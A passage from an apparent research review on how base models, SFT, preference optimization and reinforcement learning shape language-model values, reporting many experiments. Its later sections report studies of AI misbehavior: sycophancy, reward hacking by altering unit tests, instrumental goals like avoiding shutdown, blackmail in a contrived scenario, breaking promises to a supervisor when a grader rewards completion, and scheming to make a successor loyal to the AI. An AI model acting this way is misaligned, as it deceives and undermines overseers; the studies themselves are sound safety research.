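Cross-tuning used SFT data, so it doesn't show whether preference data have more influence. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained two models on each of two preference datasets with each of two algorithms, then measured how the resulting models balance honesty against kindness.

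The test comes from a psychology experiment. Someone bakes a cake and asks a friend who knows about baking how it tasted. The friend thinks it deserves between one and five stars, and has to choose one of eight replies, which are four descriptions and their negations. People who want to be both kind and informative about a one-star cake tend to choose an indirect reply such as "not amazing".

A mathematical model of polite speech, fitted earlier to people's choices, explains each reply as a compromise between three goals. It gives reply u to a cake worth s stars the probability

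P(u|s) ∝ exp( α · [ω_inf · U_inf + ω_soc · U_soc + ω_pre · U_pre] )

where each U is the utility of the reply for one goal, each ω is the weight on that goal, and α sets how consistently the speaker picks the best reply.

- Informational utility (U_inf) is the logarithm of the probability that a listener who hears the reply will infer the true number of stars.
- Social utility (U_soc) is the number of stars that the listener will infer on average, so it is higher for more flattering replies.
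- Presentational utility (U_pre) is higher when the reply makes the speaker appear to have a certain balance of honesty and kindness. A number φ sets this balance, with 1 for pure honesty and 0 for pure kindness.

The presentational goal explains why a speaker might say "not amazing", which reveals that the cake was poor but also shows that the speaker cares about the baker's feelings. Murthy and colleagues asked each language model to choose replies in 13 such situations, then estimated the weights and φ that best explained its choices. The weights summarize the model's behavior and do not show that the network calculates anything like these utilities.

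The two starting models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The preference datasets were UltraFeedback, which favors answers that are truthful and follow instructions, and HH-RLHF, a set of human judgments from Anthropic with more emphasis on harmlessness. The algorithms were PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and DPO. For each of the eight combinations, the researchers trained the model on the preferred answers with SFT, then ran one pass of preference optimization and tested checkpoints along the way.

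All the estimates changed most in the first quarter of preference optimization. After that, the models stabilized but did not converge. With either dataset and either algorithm, Qwen gave more weight to information and less to presentation than Llama did. It also generally gave less weight to kindness, though this difference was smaller.

The tuning data had the expected effects. Both models ended with more weight on information after UltraFeedback and more weight on kindness after HH-RLHF, and the second effect was clearer with DPO. Murthy and colleagues conclude that the dataset shifts a path the starting model has already set, and that the base model and its pretraining data "may have an outsized impact". The caution is appropriate because the study does not divide the variance between the base model and the dataset.

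The formula for the KL-penalized optimum also predicts a lasting gap between two models that have different reference policies and receive the same rewards. A plateau after early changes does not show that the models had learned all they could from the data, because DPO with a fixed reference slows down as training proceeds and one pass over the data is a short run.

The PPO runs are a weaker test of the preference data than the DPO runs because a single reward model, ArmoRM, scored the answers for both datasets. Switching datasets changed the prompts and the SFT examples but not the reward. ArmoRM had also trained on parts of both datasets. This may explain why φ ended at about 0.7 in all four PPO combinations, whereas with DPO it came close to 1 for Qwen and stayed lower for Llama.

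Two features of the setup also affect how to interpret the base effect. Every model went through SFT on the preferred answers before preference optimization. Murthy and colleagues note that this shared step may have reduced the differences they were looking for, and a study in the next section finds that SFT sets most of a model's values. Both starting models were also Instruct releases, which Alibaba and Meta had already post-trained on their own preference data, so part of the gap between Qwen and Llama may come from that data rather than from pretraining.

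In a separate test of commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, telling the models in the prompt to be kind or to be informative shifted the same estimates strongly, and by more than similar instructions shift people's. A sentence in the prompt can therefore easily change a model's default balance, even when that balance is hard to change with general preference data.

### Reward models and the choice between freedom and love

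Pretraining can also influence behavior through the reward model, which is built on a base model too. If the reward model inherits values from its base, its rewards don't match the intended preferences. This problem is separate from preference collapse, which can happen even with a perfect reward model.

Christian and colleagues examined reward models with a method called exhaustive token search. They gave the reward model a question that calls for a one-word answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", then scored every token in its vocabulary as the answer and ranked the results. Because the search tries every token instead of sampling, it always finds the highest- and lowest-scoring single-token answers.

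In an earlier study, several of the same researchers used this search on 10 leading reward models, some based on Google's Gemma 2 and others on Meta's Llama 3. When they compared the models' rankings in pairs, whether the two models shared a base explained 27 percent of the variance in how much their rankings differed. One developer had trained a Gemma-based model and a Llama-based model on the same preference data. When scoring answers to what the greatest thing ever is, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the Llama-based model to versions of "Freedom".

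Christian and colleagues then tested whether this was part of a wider pattern. They used psychologists' published word lists for agency, which concerns individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and communion, which concerns relationships (love, family, friendship). They scored these words as answers to 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the models ranked words for the worst thing ever. The reversal matters because a model that simply gave certain words high scores would favor them in both cases. The difference was medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. On average, the 10 best-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, compared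 with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based ones.

A second set of word lists, for five moral themes, gave less consistent results. Gemma-based models ranked words about care higher than Llama-based models did as the best thing and lower as the worst thing, which is the pattern expected from a real difference in values. The rankings of words about authority, loyalty and sanctity did not reverse in this way, so those differences may have more to do with the words than with the values. Model size also complicates the comparison, because three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion.

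Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the language models from which developers build reward models. They compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to agency and communion words. Llama ranked agency words higher, and Gemma ranked communion words higher. This difference was already present in the pretrained models and remained in the instruction-tuned releases.

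They also used the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities to calculate the reward that would turn one model into the other. Tokens that neither model would produce dominate this ratio, so they multiplied it by the average of the two probabilities. For the step from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B to the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" had the highest value of the 85,517 shared tokens, and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

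To isolate the effect of the base model, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical settings and data. In runs on Skywork, a set of about 77,000 preference pairs, scores for agency words such as "choice" rose in the Gemma-based model, and scores for communion words such as "families" rose in the Llama-based one. The gap between the two models narrowed during the first third of training, then stayed roughly constant and did not close.

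The researchers also trained on sets of about 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second source, Unified Feedback. The gap shrank as the data grew, and about 100,000 pairs were enough to remove most of it. The source of the data made little difference.

The figure of 100,000 applies only to these two models. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the reward model favored communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. The gap between the Qwen-based and Llama-based models did not narrow during training on Skywork and remained after training on 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback. If the researchers had started with Llama and Qwen, they would have concluded that preference data hardly reduce the bias.

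Two reward models from a different team, one built on Llama and the other on Gemma, still differed greatly after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. That team's method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its values. The training method can therefore matter as much as the amount of data.

The formula for the optimum shows how a bias the reward model inherits from its base could reach the finished chat model. Suppose that switching that base from Gemma to Llama raises the score of "Freedom" relative to "Love" by 0.5. With beta at 0.1, this would multiply the odds of "Freedom" over "Love" by exp(5), or about 150. If the chat model is also based on Llama, its reference policy already favors "Freedom", which adds to the effect.

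This calculation shows only what could happen, because Christian and colleagues measured the scores of reward models and did not train chat models with them. One-word answers are also unusual outputs, though the earlier study found similar patterns in answers of several tokens.

A reward model can have a different base from the chat model it helps train. ArmoRM, which scored the answers in Murthy and colleagues' PPO runs, is based on Llama 3 8B. The Qwen models therefore learned from a reward model with a Llama base, so the comparison between Qwen and Llama did not fully separate the two families. Training the same chat model with reward models that differ only in their base would directly measure the effect of the reward model's base.

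### The same procedure from a base model and an instruction-tuned one

The politeness study and the reward model training runs both started from Instruct models, which raises the question of how much the earlier post-training matters. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied the same training to the Llama 3.1 8B base model and to its Instruct version.

Consistency training tries to make a model more consistent by using its own selected or improved answers as SFT examples. In one version, the model writes three answers to a prompt, and the procedure keeps the one to which the model assigns the highest average log-probability per token. In another, the model writes a draft and then improves it. The approach is cheap because it needs no human labels, but it can also reinforce flaws the model already has.

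To study this risk, Africa and Mani first gave each model a known fault. For sycophancy, they used about 20 examples in which a user correctly works out the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirms it. The models then tended to confirm wrong answers too. The other faults were reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded), emergent misalignment (broad misbehavior after training on risky financial advice) and a spurious correlation (treating any restaurant review that mentions ambiance as positive). Africa and Mani then applied five kinds of consistency training, with five seeds each, and measured the change in how often the fault appeared, in percentage points.

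| Fault | Starting from the base model | Starting from the Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | +19.8 | −0.2 |
| Reward hacking | −16.0 | −14.9 |
| Emergent misalignment | −2.6 | −0.3 |
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +1.8 |

Consistency training made the model much more sycophantic when it started from the base model, but had no effect on sycophancy on average when it started from the Instruct model. For reward hacking, the starting model made almost no difference.

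Africa and Mani conclude that RLHF protects a model against this rise in sycophancy. The comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF, because the Instruct version also went through the rest of Meta's post-training. The sycophancy rate before consistency training could also matter, since a model that already agrees with most wrong answers has little room to get worse. That rate averaged 78 percent across all the models in the study, with wide variation.

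Both starting points went through the same procedure, but their training data differed because each model wrote its own answers. In a separate test on reward hacking in Llama 3.1 8B, Africa and Mani changed only the source of the answers. When another Llama 3.1 8B model, without the reward-hacking training, wrote half the answers, the reduction in reward hacking doubled from 19.5 to 39.0 points. When Llama 3.1 70B Instruct wrote half, the reduction fell from 24.9 to 2.4 points. The source of the answers can therefore have a large effect even when the initial weights stay the same, and answers from a stronger model are not always better.

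### Limits of the crossed designs

Each grid has only two or three starting models, and all of those that the researchers trained have 11 billion parameters or fewer. A base effect measured on two models may not hold for others, and the Qwen result shows how much adding one model can change the answer. Similarly, the effect of the tuning data may not hold for datasets outside the grid.

The base effect also combines several causes, because Gemma, Llama and Qwen differ in pretraining data, architecture, tokenizer and training recipe. A crossed design does not separate their effects. Isolating the effect of pretraining data requires training the same architecture on different data, as the experiments in a later section do.

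When experiments start from Instruct releases, differences between the models may come from earlier post-training as well as pretraining. This is less of a problem for the reward models, because Christian and colleagues found the same difference between agency and communion in the pretrained versions of Gemma and Llama. Murthy and colleagues did not run a comparable check on pretrained Qwen and Llama, so their result is better evidence that the starting checkpoint matters than that pretraining matters.

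Itzhak et al., Christian et al. and Africa et al. all used LoRA, which restricts how training can change the weights. The gap between the official T5 release and its reproductions suggests that fuller training can move a model further from its base. In the Llama 2 and Mistral check, however, the developers had tuned all the weights and the models still grouped by base, so LoRA alone can't explain the base model's effect.

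Most of the tuning data in these studies were also not meant to change the behavior the researchers measured. Neither Flan nor Tulu 2 was designed to correct belief bias, and general preference pairs rarely concern the greatest thing ever. Data aimed at the behavior can work much faster. To validate their log-ratio method, Christian and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B on 360 examples that answered questions about the greatest thing ever with one of 10 words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience". The model then answered each of nine versions of the question it had not seen in training with one of those words. The test isn't directly comparable with the reward model runs, since it used SFT on a chat model and repeated the examples 50 times. But it does show that a few hundred examples that address a preference directly can change it, even if it can persist through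 tens of thousands of general comparisons.

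## Measuring behavior after each stage of post-training

Crossed experiments mostly compare models at the end of training. Testing the same model after each stage shows when a behavior appears and whether later training changes it. In several such studies, SFT caused the largest change and later stages added little. In others, reinforcement learning changed behavior considerably, sometimes in ways that ordinary tests would not detect.

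### Political stances during SFT

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, ranging from 3 to 8 billion parameters, and tested them at regular intervals during SFT and preference optimization. The test has 550 questions on 11 contested topics, including immigration, abortion and the death penalty. Each model answers every question five times, and GPT-4o estimates the probability that each answer supports the topic, opposes it or is neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92 percent of them.

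For each topic, the researchers average these probabilities and calculate two quantities. Drift magnitude is the average probability of a stance at the end of a training stage minus its average probability at the start. If a model's answers support immigration with an average probability of 0.20 before SFT and 0.35 after, the drift magnitude for support is +0.15. Drift time is the fraction of the stage's steps that pass before the probability gets close to its highest or lowest value, so a small value means the probability changed early.

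Bhatia and colleagues trained a copy of each base model on each of two SFT datasets. WildChat contains real conversations with ChatGPT, and Alpaca contains tasks and answers that an older OpenAI model generated. On immigration, training on WildChat raised Llama 3 3B's probability of a neutral stance by 0.38. Alpaca raised it by only 0.01 but raised the probability of a supportive stance by 0.15. The change with WildChat took 9 percent of the training steps.

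The models had picked up the stances in their training data. Among examples related to the test questions, 72 percent of those from WildChat were neutral and 67 percent of those from Alpaca were supportive. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62 percent were refusals, so part of the new neutrality may be a habit of declining to answer. Both datasets were designed to teach general instruction following, and the change in values was a side effect.

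### Why ordinary preference data changed little

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the SFT checkpoints on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF with PPO, DPO and SimPO. The stances from SFT largely stayed in place, but the paper's description of the effect as "minimal to no value drift" is too strong for some of its results. On UltraFeedback, SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27 and PPO raised it by 0.20, both more than the 0.15 that SFT on Alpaca added to support for immigration. Most of the other changes listed for UltraFeedback were below 0.15.

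They attribute this to the datasets' small value gap, meaning that the chosen and rejected answers in a pair usually take about the same stance and tend to differ in length, tone or style instead. This fits the formula for the KL-penalized optimum, in which answers with equal rewards keep the odds relative to each other that they had under the reference policy, here the SFT checkpoint.

To test the explanation, the researchers built a dataset with a wide value gap. For 9,453 prompts from the two preference datasets, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote one answer that supported a position and one that opposed it. One version of the dataset marks the supporting answer as preferred, and the other marks the opposing answer. The table shows how much the probability of the preferred stance changed in Llama 3 3B, starting from its WildChat checkpoint.

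| Topic and preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration, oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion, support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion, oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Death penalty, support | 0.00 | +0.30 | −0.01 |
| Death penalty, oppose | +0.14 | +0.81 | −0.01 |

Preference data can therefore override what SFT taught, at least with DPO. The model's probability of opposing abortion rose by 0.90, so it was at most 0.10 before DPO and at least 0.90 after. This result doesn't fit Bhatia and colleagues' conclusion that DPO amplifies stances the SFT checkpoint already favors and moves only partway towards others.

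The DPO runs also used a learning rate 20 times as high as the PPO and SimPO runs, which could explain much of the difference between the algorithms. PPO did not always preserve the SFT stances either. Starting from an Alpaca checkpoint, it raised opposition to progressive economic policies by 0.54. That figure may be wrong, because the published results list identical drift magnitudes for the Llama and Qwen models trained on Alpaca, and at least one set must be a mistake.

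Bhatia and colleagues appear to make another error in discussing beta. They correctly report that a large beta keeps the model close to the reference policy in PPO. For DPO, they write that a smaller beta increases adherence to the reference and a larger one allows stronger updates, and they say their own runs confirm this. But a smaller beta lets the model move further from the reference in DPO too, as Liu, Liu and Cohan's runs showed. A larger beta does multiply the gradient, which might speed up the early part of a run, but it doesn't weaken the constraint that keeps the model close to the reference.

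### Reversing a preference that SFT taught

A model's resistance to later training also depends on the training method. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used survey questions that most Democrats answered differently from most Republicans. They trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model with SFT on 11 mixtures of the two parties' answers, from 0 to 100 percent Democratic. The resulting 11 checkpoints ranged from one that almost always gave the Republican answer to one that almost always gave the Democratic answer. They then trained every checkpoint on each of the 11 mixtures.

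A second round of SFT erased the starting preference. Every checkpoint ended up balanced when the new data were between 40 and 60 percent Democratic. DPO kept much more of the starting preference. Balanced data left each checkpoint close to where it began, and an extreme checkpoint required a clear majority of answers from the other side to become balanced. The formula again predicts this, since balanced labels reward neither side.

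The researchers also used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares the rewards of several sampled answers to the same prompt. For some checkpoints, no mixture could restore balance on the training paths that included GRPO, probably because all the sampled answers sided with one party, which left no difference in reward to learn from.

Models with similar final preferences also differed in how easily those preferences could be reversed. Liu, Xu and colleagues prompted models that favored Democratic answers after two stages to choose the Republican answer instead. This flipped 39 percent of the Democratic answers in models that had been balanced after the first stage, but 14 percent in models that had already favored Democrats. Shrinking the weight changes from the final stage flipped 59 percent of answers in models that had first favored Republicans, but 1 percent in models that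 had favored Democrats throughout. Testing only the final answers would miss these differences, much as it missed the history of the realigned models in Huang, Chen and Dong's experiments.

### Safety across the OLMo 3 checkpoints

Olmo 3's public checkpoints let other researchers test each stage of a full pipeline. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), Latif, Dailey and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter models harmful requests from two benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of final answers that gave substantive help. "Think" is the reasoning version, and "Instruct" answers without a thinking trace.

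| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Think, final | 7.6 | 15.3 |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Instruct, final | 3.9 | 9.8 |

SFT accounted for nearly all of the improvement over the base model. The later stages changed the rates by only a few points, but that was enough to double Instruct's failures on AILuminate. DPO raised the unsafe rate in both versions. Reinforcement learning then lowered it on SORRY-Bench, though neither final model was as safe as the Instruct SFT checkpoint.

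SFT may have made the largest change partly because it came first. The RL-Zero models, which were trained with reinforcement learning without SFT before it, had unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench ranging from 10.3 percent after training on instruction following to 55.7 percent after training on general chat. Some of the low rates may reflect poor answers, because the judge counts only substantive help as unsafe. Even so, reinforcement learning moved the base model's unsafe rate by tens of points in one direction or by more than 16 in the other, depending on the data and reward.

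A behavior can also become more common during post-training and then less common. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tested OLMo 3 checkpoints on 76 tasks for instrumental convergence, the tendency to pursue intermediate goals that serve almost any purpose, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. The behavior appeared on 25 percent of tasks after SFT, 38 percent after DPO, 46 percent after 200 steps of reinforcement learning and 12 percent in the final model. DPO added the behavior on 18 tasks and removed it on eight, so the net increase of 10 understates how many tasks changed. The rates are imprecise because there were so few tasks, and the interval for DPO runs from 28 to 49 percent.

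Other traits show no consistent trend after SFT. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examined unintended habits that the Tulu 3 models learned from their SFT data. DPO and reinforcement learning strengthened some habits and weakened others in ways the researchers couldn't predict, but generally didn't remove them. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fitted a model of risky choices to the OLMo 3 checkpoints and found no systematic change after either DPO or reinforcement learning.

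### Gemini with and without the later stages

In June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result for much larger models in a post titled *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*. The team applied only SFT, using Gemini's own data, to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. It then compared these models with the production versions, which had also gone through reinforcement learning and any other later training.

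The tests covered several kinds of behavior:

- Alignment dilemmas measured how often the model made the wrong decision and how often it recognized that it was in a test.
- Safety tests measured unsafe answers to harmful requests and needless refusals of harmless ones.
- A coding task gave the model a chance to cheat when optimizing a program against a timing script.
- A set of 50,000 anonymized user prompts showed how often various behaviors appeared in more ordinary use.

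The SFT-only and production models scored about the same throughout, which surprised the team. They credit "the combination of pretraining and SFT" for most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two, because both models in each pair share their pretraining and SFT. The team also warns against applying the result to other model families or future versions of Gemini.

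Readers of Google DeepMind's post suggested other explanations. Gemini's reinforcement learning for safety may be weak, and a developer that trained harder on safety at this stage would then see a larger effect. The tests may also miss the properties that reinforcement learning changes. Another reader asked whether "SFT" included training on the outputs of a model that had received special instructions, which would copy behavior from that model.

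### Swapping the teacher's answers

The team's next post looked into what SFT copies. Google DeepMind studied three traits that appeared in Gemini after SFT but not in OLMo:

- Negative emotion is the distress a model expresses when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong.
- Date confusion is doubt that the year is really 2026, measured on 800 requests to summarize documents from that year.
- Blackmail is measured in a contrived scenario that gives an AI agent the opportunity and a motive.

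Post-training diffing replaces parts of one developer's SFT pipeline with parts of another's until a trait disappears. The researchers trained the Gemini 3 Flash base model several times on the same 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's SFT data, changing only the teacher, the model that wrote the answers. With answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the trained model showed date confusion and engaged in blackmail. These traits largely disappeared with OLMo's original answers, which came from the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Training on answers from Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1 also moved the model's scores towards the teacher's.

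The trained models showed less date confusion than their teachers but more blackmail. Negative emotion fell when the researchers switched from Gemini's prompts to OLMo's, and then hardly depended on which model had written the answers. OLMo's low blackmail score may reflect limited ability instead of better behavior, because OLMo almost never recognized the opportunity for blackmail.

The researchers then looked for the examples responsible. About 7 percent of the prompts had an answer that mentioned a date. Training on Gemini's answers to these prompts and OLMo's answers to the rest produced date confusion, while swapping the two sources prevented it. The prompts that involved role-play, about 5 percent of the total, had the same effect on blackmail. Yet deleting these examples from the Gemini-written data changed almost nothing. The remaining answers apparently still reflected enough of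 Gemini's general behavior to produce the traits, though the researchers don't know which features of the answers are responsible.

### Reinforcement learning inside the SFT data

The answers used for SFT often come from a model that has already gone through reinforcement learning. A new model trained on them can acquire behavior that reinforcement learning produced in the earlier model. In a stage-by-stage measurement, this behavior then appears as an effect of SFT.

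The confound affects several of the results above. An OpenAI model trained with RLHF wrote the answers in Alpaca, and ChatGPT, also trained with RLHF, wrote those in WildChat. Bhatia and colleagues trace WildChat's neutrality to GPT-3.5's tendency to refuse. The contrast between the two datasets therefore partly reflects differences between two models that had already been through preference training. DeepSeek R1, one of the teachers for OLMo 3's reasoning model, had also been trained with reinforcement learning. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the Instruct model's SFT data includes answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.

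Training on a model's answers can pass on its preferences even when the answers don't mention them. Liu, Xu and colleagues had teacher models with opposite political, educational or religious leanings answer 5,000 questions from tests of mathematics, knowledge or common sense. They then trained smaller models on these answers. The smaller models shifted towards their teachers' leanings in every combination, including when the two models came from different families. Filtering SFT data for opinions would not remove this influence.

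Google DeepMind's team concludes that if reinforcement learning can give one model a desired behavior, SFT on that model's answers can pass the behavior to later models more easily. This would also explain why production Gemini looks so much like its SFT-only version. Later training may have little left to add because the SFT answers already contain the results of earlier reinforcement learning. Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of the same base model, one on a teacher's answers from before its reinforcement learning and the other on the same teacher's answers from afterwards.

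### Reinforcement learning that rewards good behavior

Common preference data may change values little because they barely reward one value over another. OpenAI researchers tested what happens when the reward does target such behavior. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, wrote descriptions of 15 traits, including honesty, fairness and openness to correction. A language model turned these into realistic conversations in 12 fields, each with criteria for a good response. (A later section covers OpenAI's attempts to shape behavior earlier, during midtraining.)

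They then ran reinforcement learning twice from the same starting point with the same amount of computation. One run used OpenAI's standard data, and the other replaced 5 percent of that data with the new conversations. The second model scored higher on 44 of 53 other tests of alignment, safety and health advice, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It had statistically significant gains on 30 tests and significant losses on three. On the 16 tests based on real user data, the average gain was 3.6 points.

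To isolate the effect of the reward, a control run used the same 5 percent of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following. This model showed no significant gain on any of 10 representative tests, while the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven. The improvement also carried over between subjects. A model whose 5 percent contained only health conversations scored 0.400 on avoiding cheating in impossible coding tasks, compared with 0.136 for the standard model.

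Part of the gain comes from the new model refusing more often. Refusals rose from 13.2 to 23.9 percent on the alignment tests and from 1.5 to 2.7 percent in everyday conversations. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the models only on cases where neither refused, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

They also tested whether the new behavior would survive harmful fine-tuning. After training on bad medical advice, the model's score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model without the reinforcement learning stage. They did not include a model trained with standard reinforcement learning in the comparison, and they acknowledge that any long reinforcement learning run might make existing behavior harder to change.

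### Growing attention to the grader

Reinforcement learning can also change what a model responds to without visibly affecting its usual behavior. A model that follows whatever its grader rewards acts like one that follows its developer's intentions, as long as the grader rewards what the developer intends. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished these cases by changing what the model believes about the grader.

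They fine-tune two copies of a checkpoint, each on a different set of synthetic documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while the company's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The documents describe these preferences but never show a model acting on them. The larger the difference in behavior between the copies, the more the model's choices depend on the grader.

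The researchers applied this to checkpoints from a single reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, which aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, but it can't finish its coding task without it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
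|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A similar pattern appeared with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across four checkpoints and 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew relative to that of users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. When the documents set any two of those other three against each other, the difference in their influence changed much less. This suggests that the grader's growing influence was not only a result of later checkpoints absorbing documents better. The increase was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two.

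Reinforcement learning that rewarded cheating had the same effect in other models. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks that they could pass by altering the unit tests. When choosing between two ways of writing Python lists, the gpt-oss version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The Kimi version shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

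The o3 evidence comes from one run and mostly from short coding tasks, so it doesn't show how common the change is. But it limits the conclusions that the Gemini comparison can support, because two models with equal scores on ordinary safety tests might still respond differently if their beliefs about the grader changed. Google DeepMind's team did not test for that.

### How "SFT decides" and "the base decides" can both hold

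The cross-tuning study of OLMo and T5 found that cognitive biases depend more on the base model than on the SFT data, while Bhatia and colleagues attribute a model's final values mainly to SFT. These conclusions are compatible because the experiments varied different things.

| Experiment | Held fixed | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-tuning of OLMo and T5 | Fine-tuning procedure | Base model and SFT data |
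| Bhatia and colleagues, preference stage | SFT checkpoint | Preference data and algorithm |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini comparison | Base model and SFT data | Whether later stages follow |
| Google DeepMind, teacher swaps | Base model and prompts | Source of the SFT answers |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues, control run | Starting model and conversations | Reward on 5 percent of the data |

Stage-by-stage studies measure how much one model changes during post-training, while crossed studies measure how much finished models differ. Suppose two base models give short replies to prompts like the moon prompt 10 and 30 percent of the time. SFT on the same data raises these figures to 60 and 80 percent, and preference optimization raises them to 62 and 82 percent. SFT accounts for 50 of the 52 points each model gained. But the 20-point difference between the finished models comes entirely from their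 bases, because both had the same post-training.

Bhatia and colleagues trained several base models, but they compared the effects of post-training stages and left the role of pretraining to future work. Their result means that SFT matters more than ordinary preference data, but it doesn't establish whether SFT matters more than the base model. It is also evidence for the influence of the starting model if that term refers to the checkpoint where preference optimization begins, because values that survive this stage were already in that checkpoint.

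The starting model's influence also depends on the behavior being measured. A model can learn a stance on immigration directly from SFT data that contain many answers about it. Where the tuning data don't specify a behavior, as in the cross-tuning and polite-speech studies, differences between starting models are more likely to persist. In Google DeepMind's experiment on negative emotion, both the tuning data and the starting model had an effect. Training the Gemini base model on OLMo's data instead of Gemini's reduced negative emotion, but the OLMo base model trained on the same OLMo data showed much less of it than the Gemini model did.

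## Experiments that change the pretraining data

The cleanest way to test the base model's influence is to pretrain several models with the same architecture and settings, changing only a chosen part of the text, and then give them all the same post-training. Apart from chance, any difference between the finished models must come from that text. Crossed experiments can't isolate the effect of pretraining data because their base models also differ in other ways. Changing only the text does not separate the starting model's effect as the initialization from its effect as the reference policy.

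Experiments that change the pretraining data are expensive. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) estimate that one 6.9-billion-parameter model costs about $35,000, and they trained only one model for each version of the data.

### Descriptions of AI in the training text

Web text contains many descriptions of AI systems that deceive people or seize power, from science fiction to technical papers on AI safety. A base model prompted to act as an AI assistant has to predict what such an assistant would do, and these descriptions could influence the prediction. Tice and colleagues call the mix of aligned and misaligned behavior that a base model shows in this role its alignment prior. To find out how much text about AI affects it, they trained models on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, in four versions:

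- The unfiltered version uses the ordinary data.
- The filtered version leaves out documents that contain AI terms or describe nonhuman intelligences behaving badly. A keyword list flagged about 9 percent of the pretraining data and 8 percent of the midtraining data, and other documents from the same data took their place.
- The misaligned version adds synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which an AI makes a harmful choice.
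- The aligned version adds the same proportion of documents in which an AI makes the right choice.

The test consists of 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of which is misaligned and would help an AI pursue almost any goal. In one question, an AI designing its successor can give the successor the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. Claude wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles, essays and podcasts, and the other 1,503 from a textbook.

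For each article question, language models wrote about 2,800 documents of each kind, in forms such as news reports, research papers and film plots. Each document describes an AI in a similar situation, what it chose and why it rejected the alternative. The textbook questions have no matching documents, so they test whether the effect extends to new situations. The table shows the percentage of misaligned choices, averaged over eight versions of the prompt. The post-trained models were also told to be helpful, honest and harmless.

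| Pretraining data | Base, article questions | Base, textbook questions | Post-trained, article questions | Post-trained, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
| Misaligned documents in midtraining only | 67.2 | 59.8 | 42.3 | 38.0 |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
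| Aligned documents in midtraining only | 6.0 | 4.3 | 13.8 | 13.3 |

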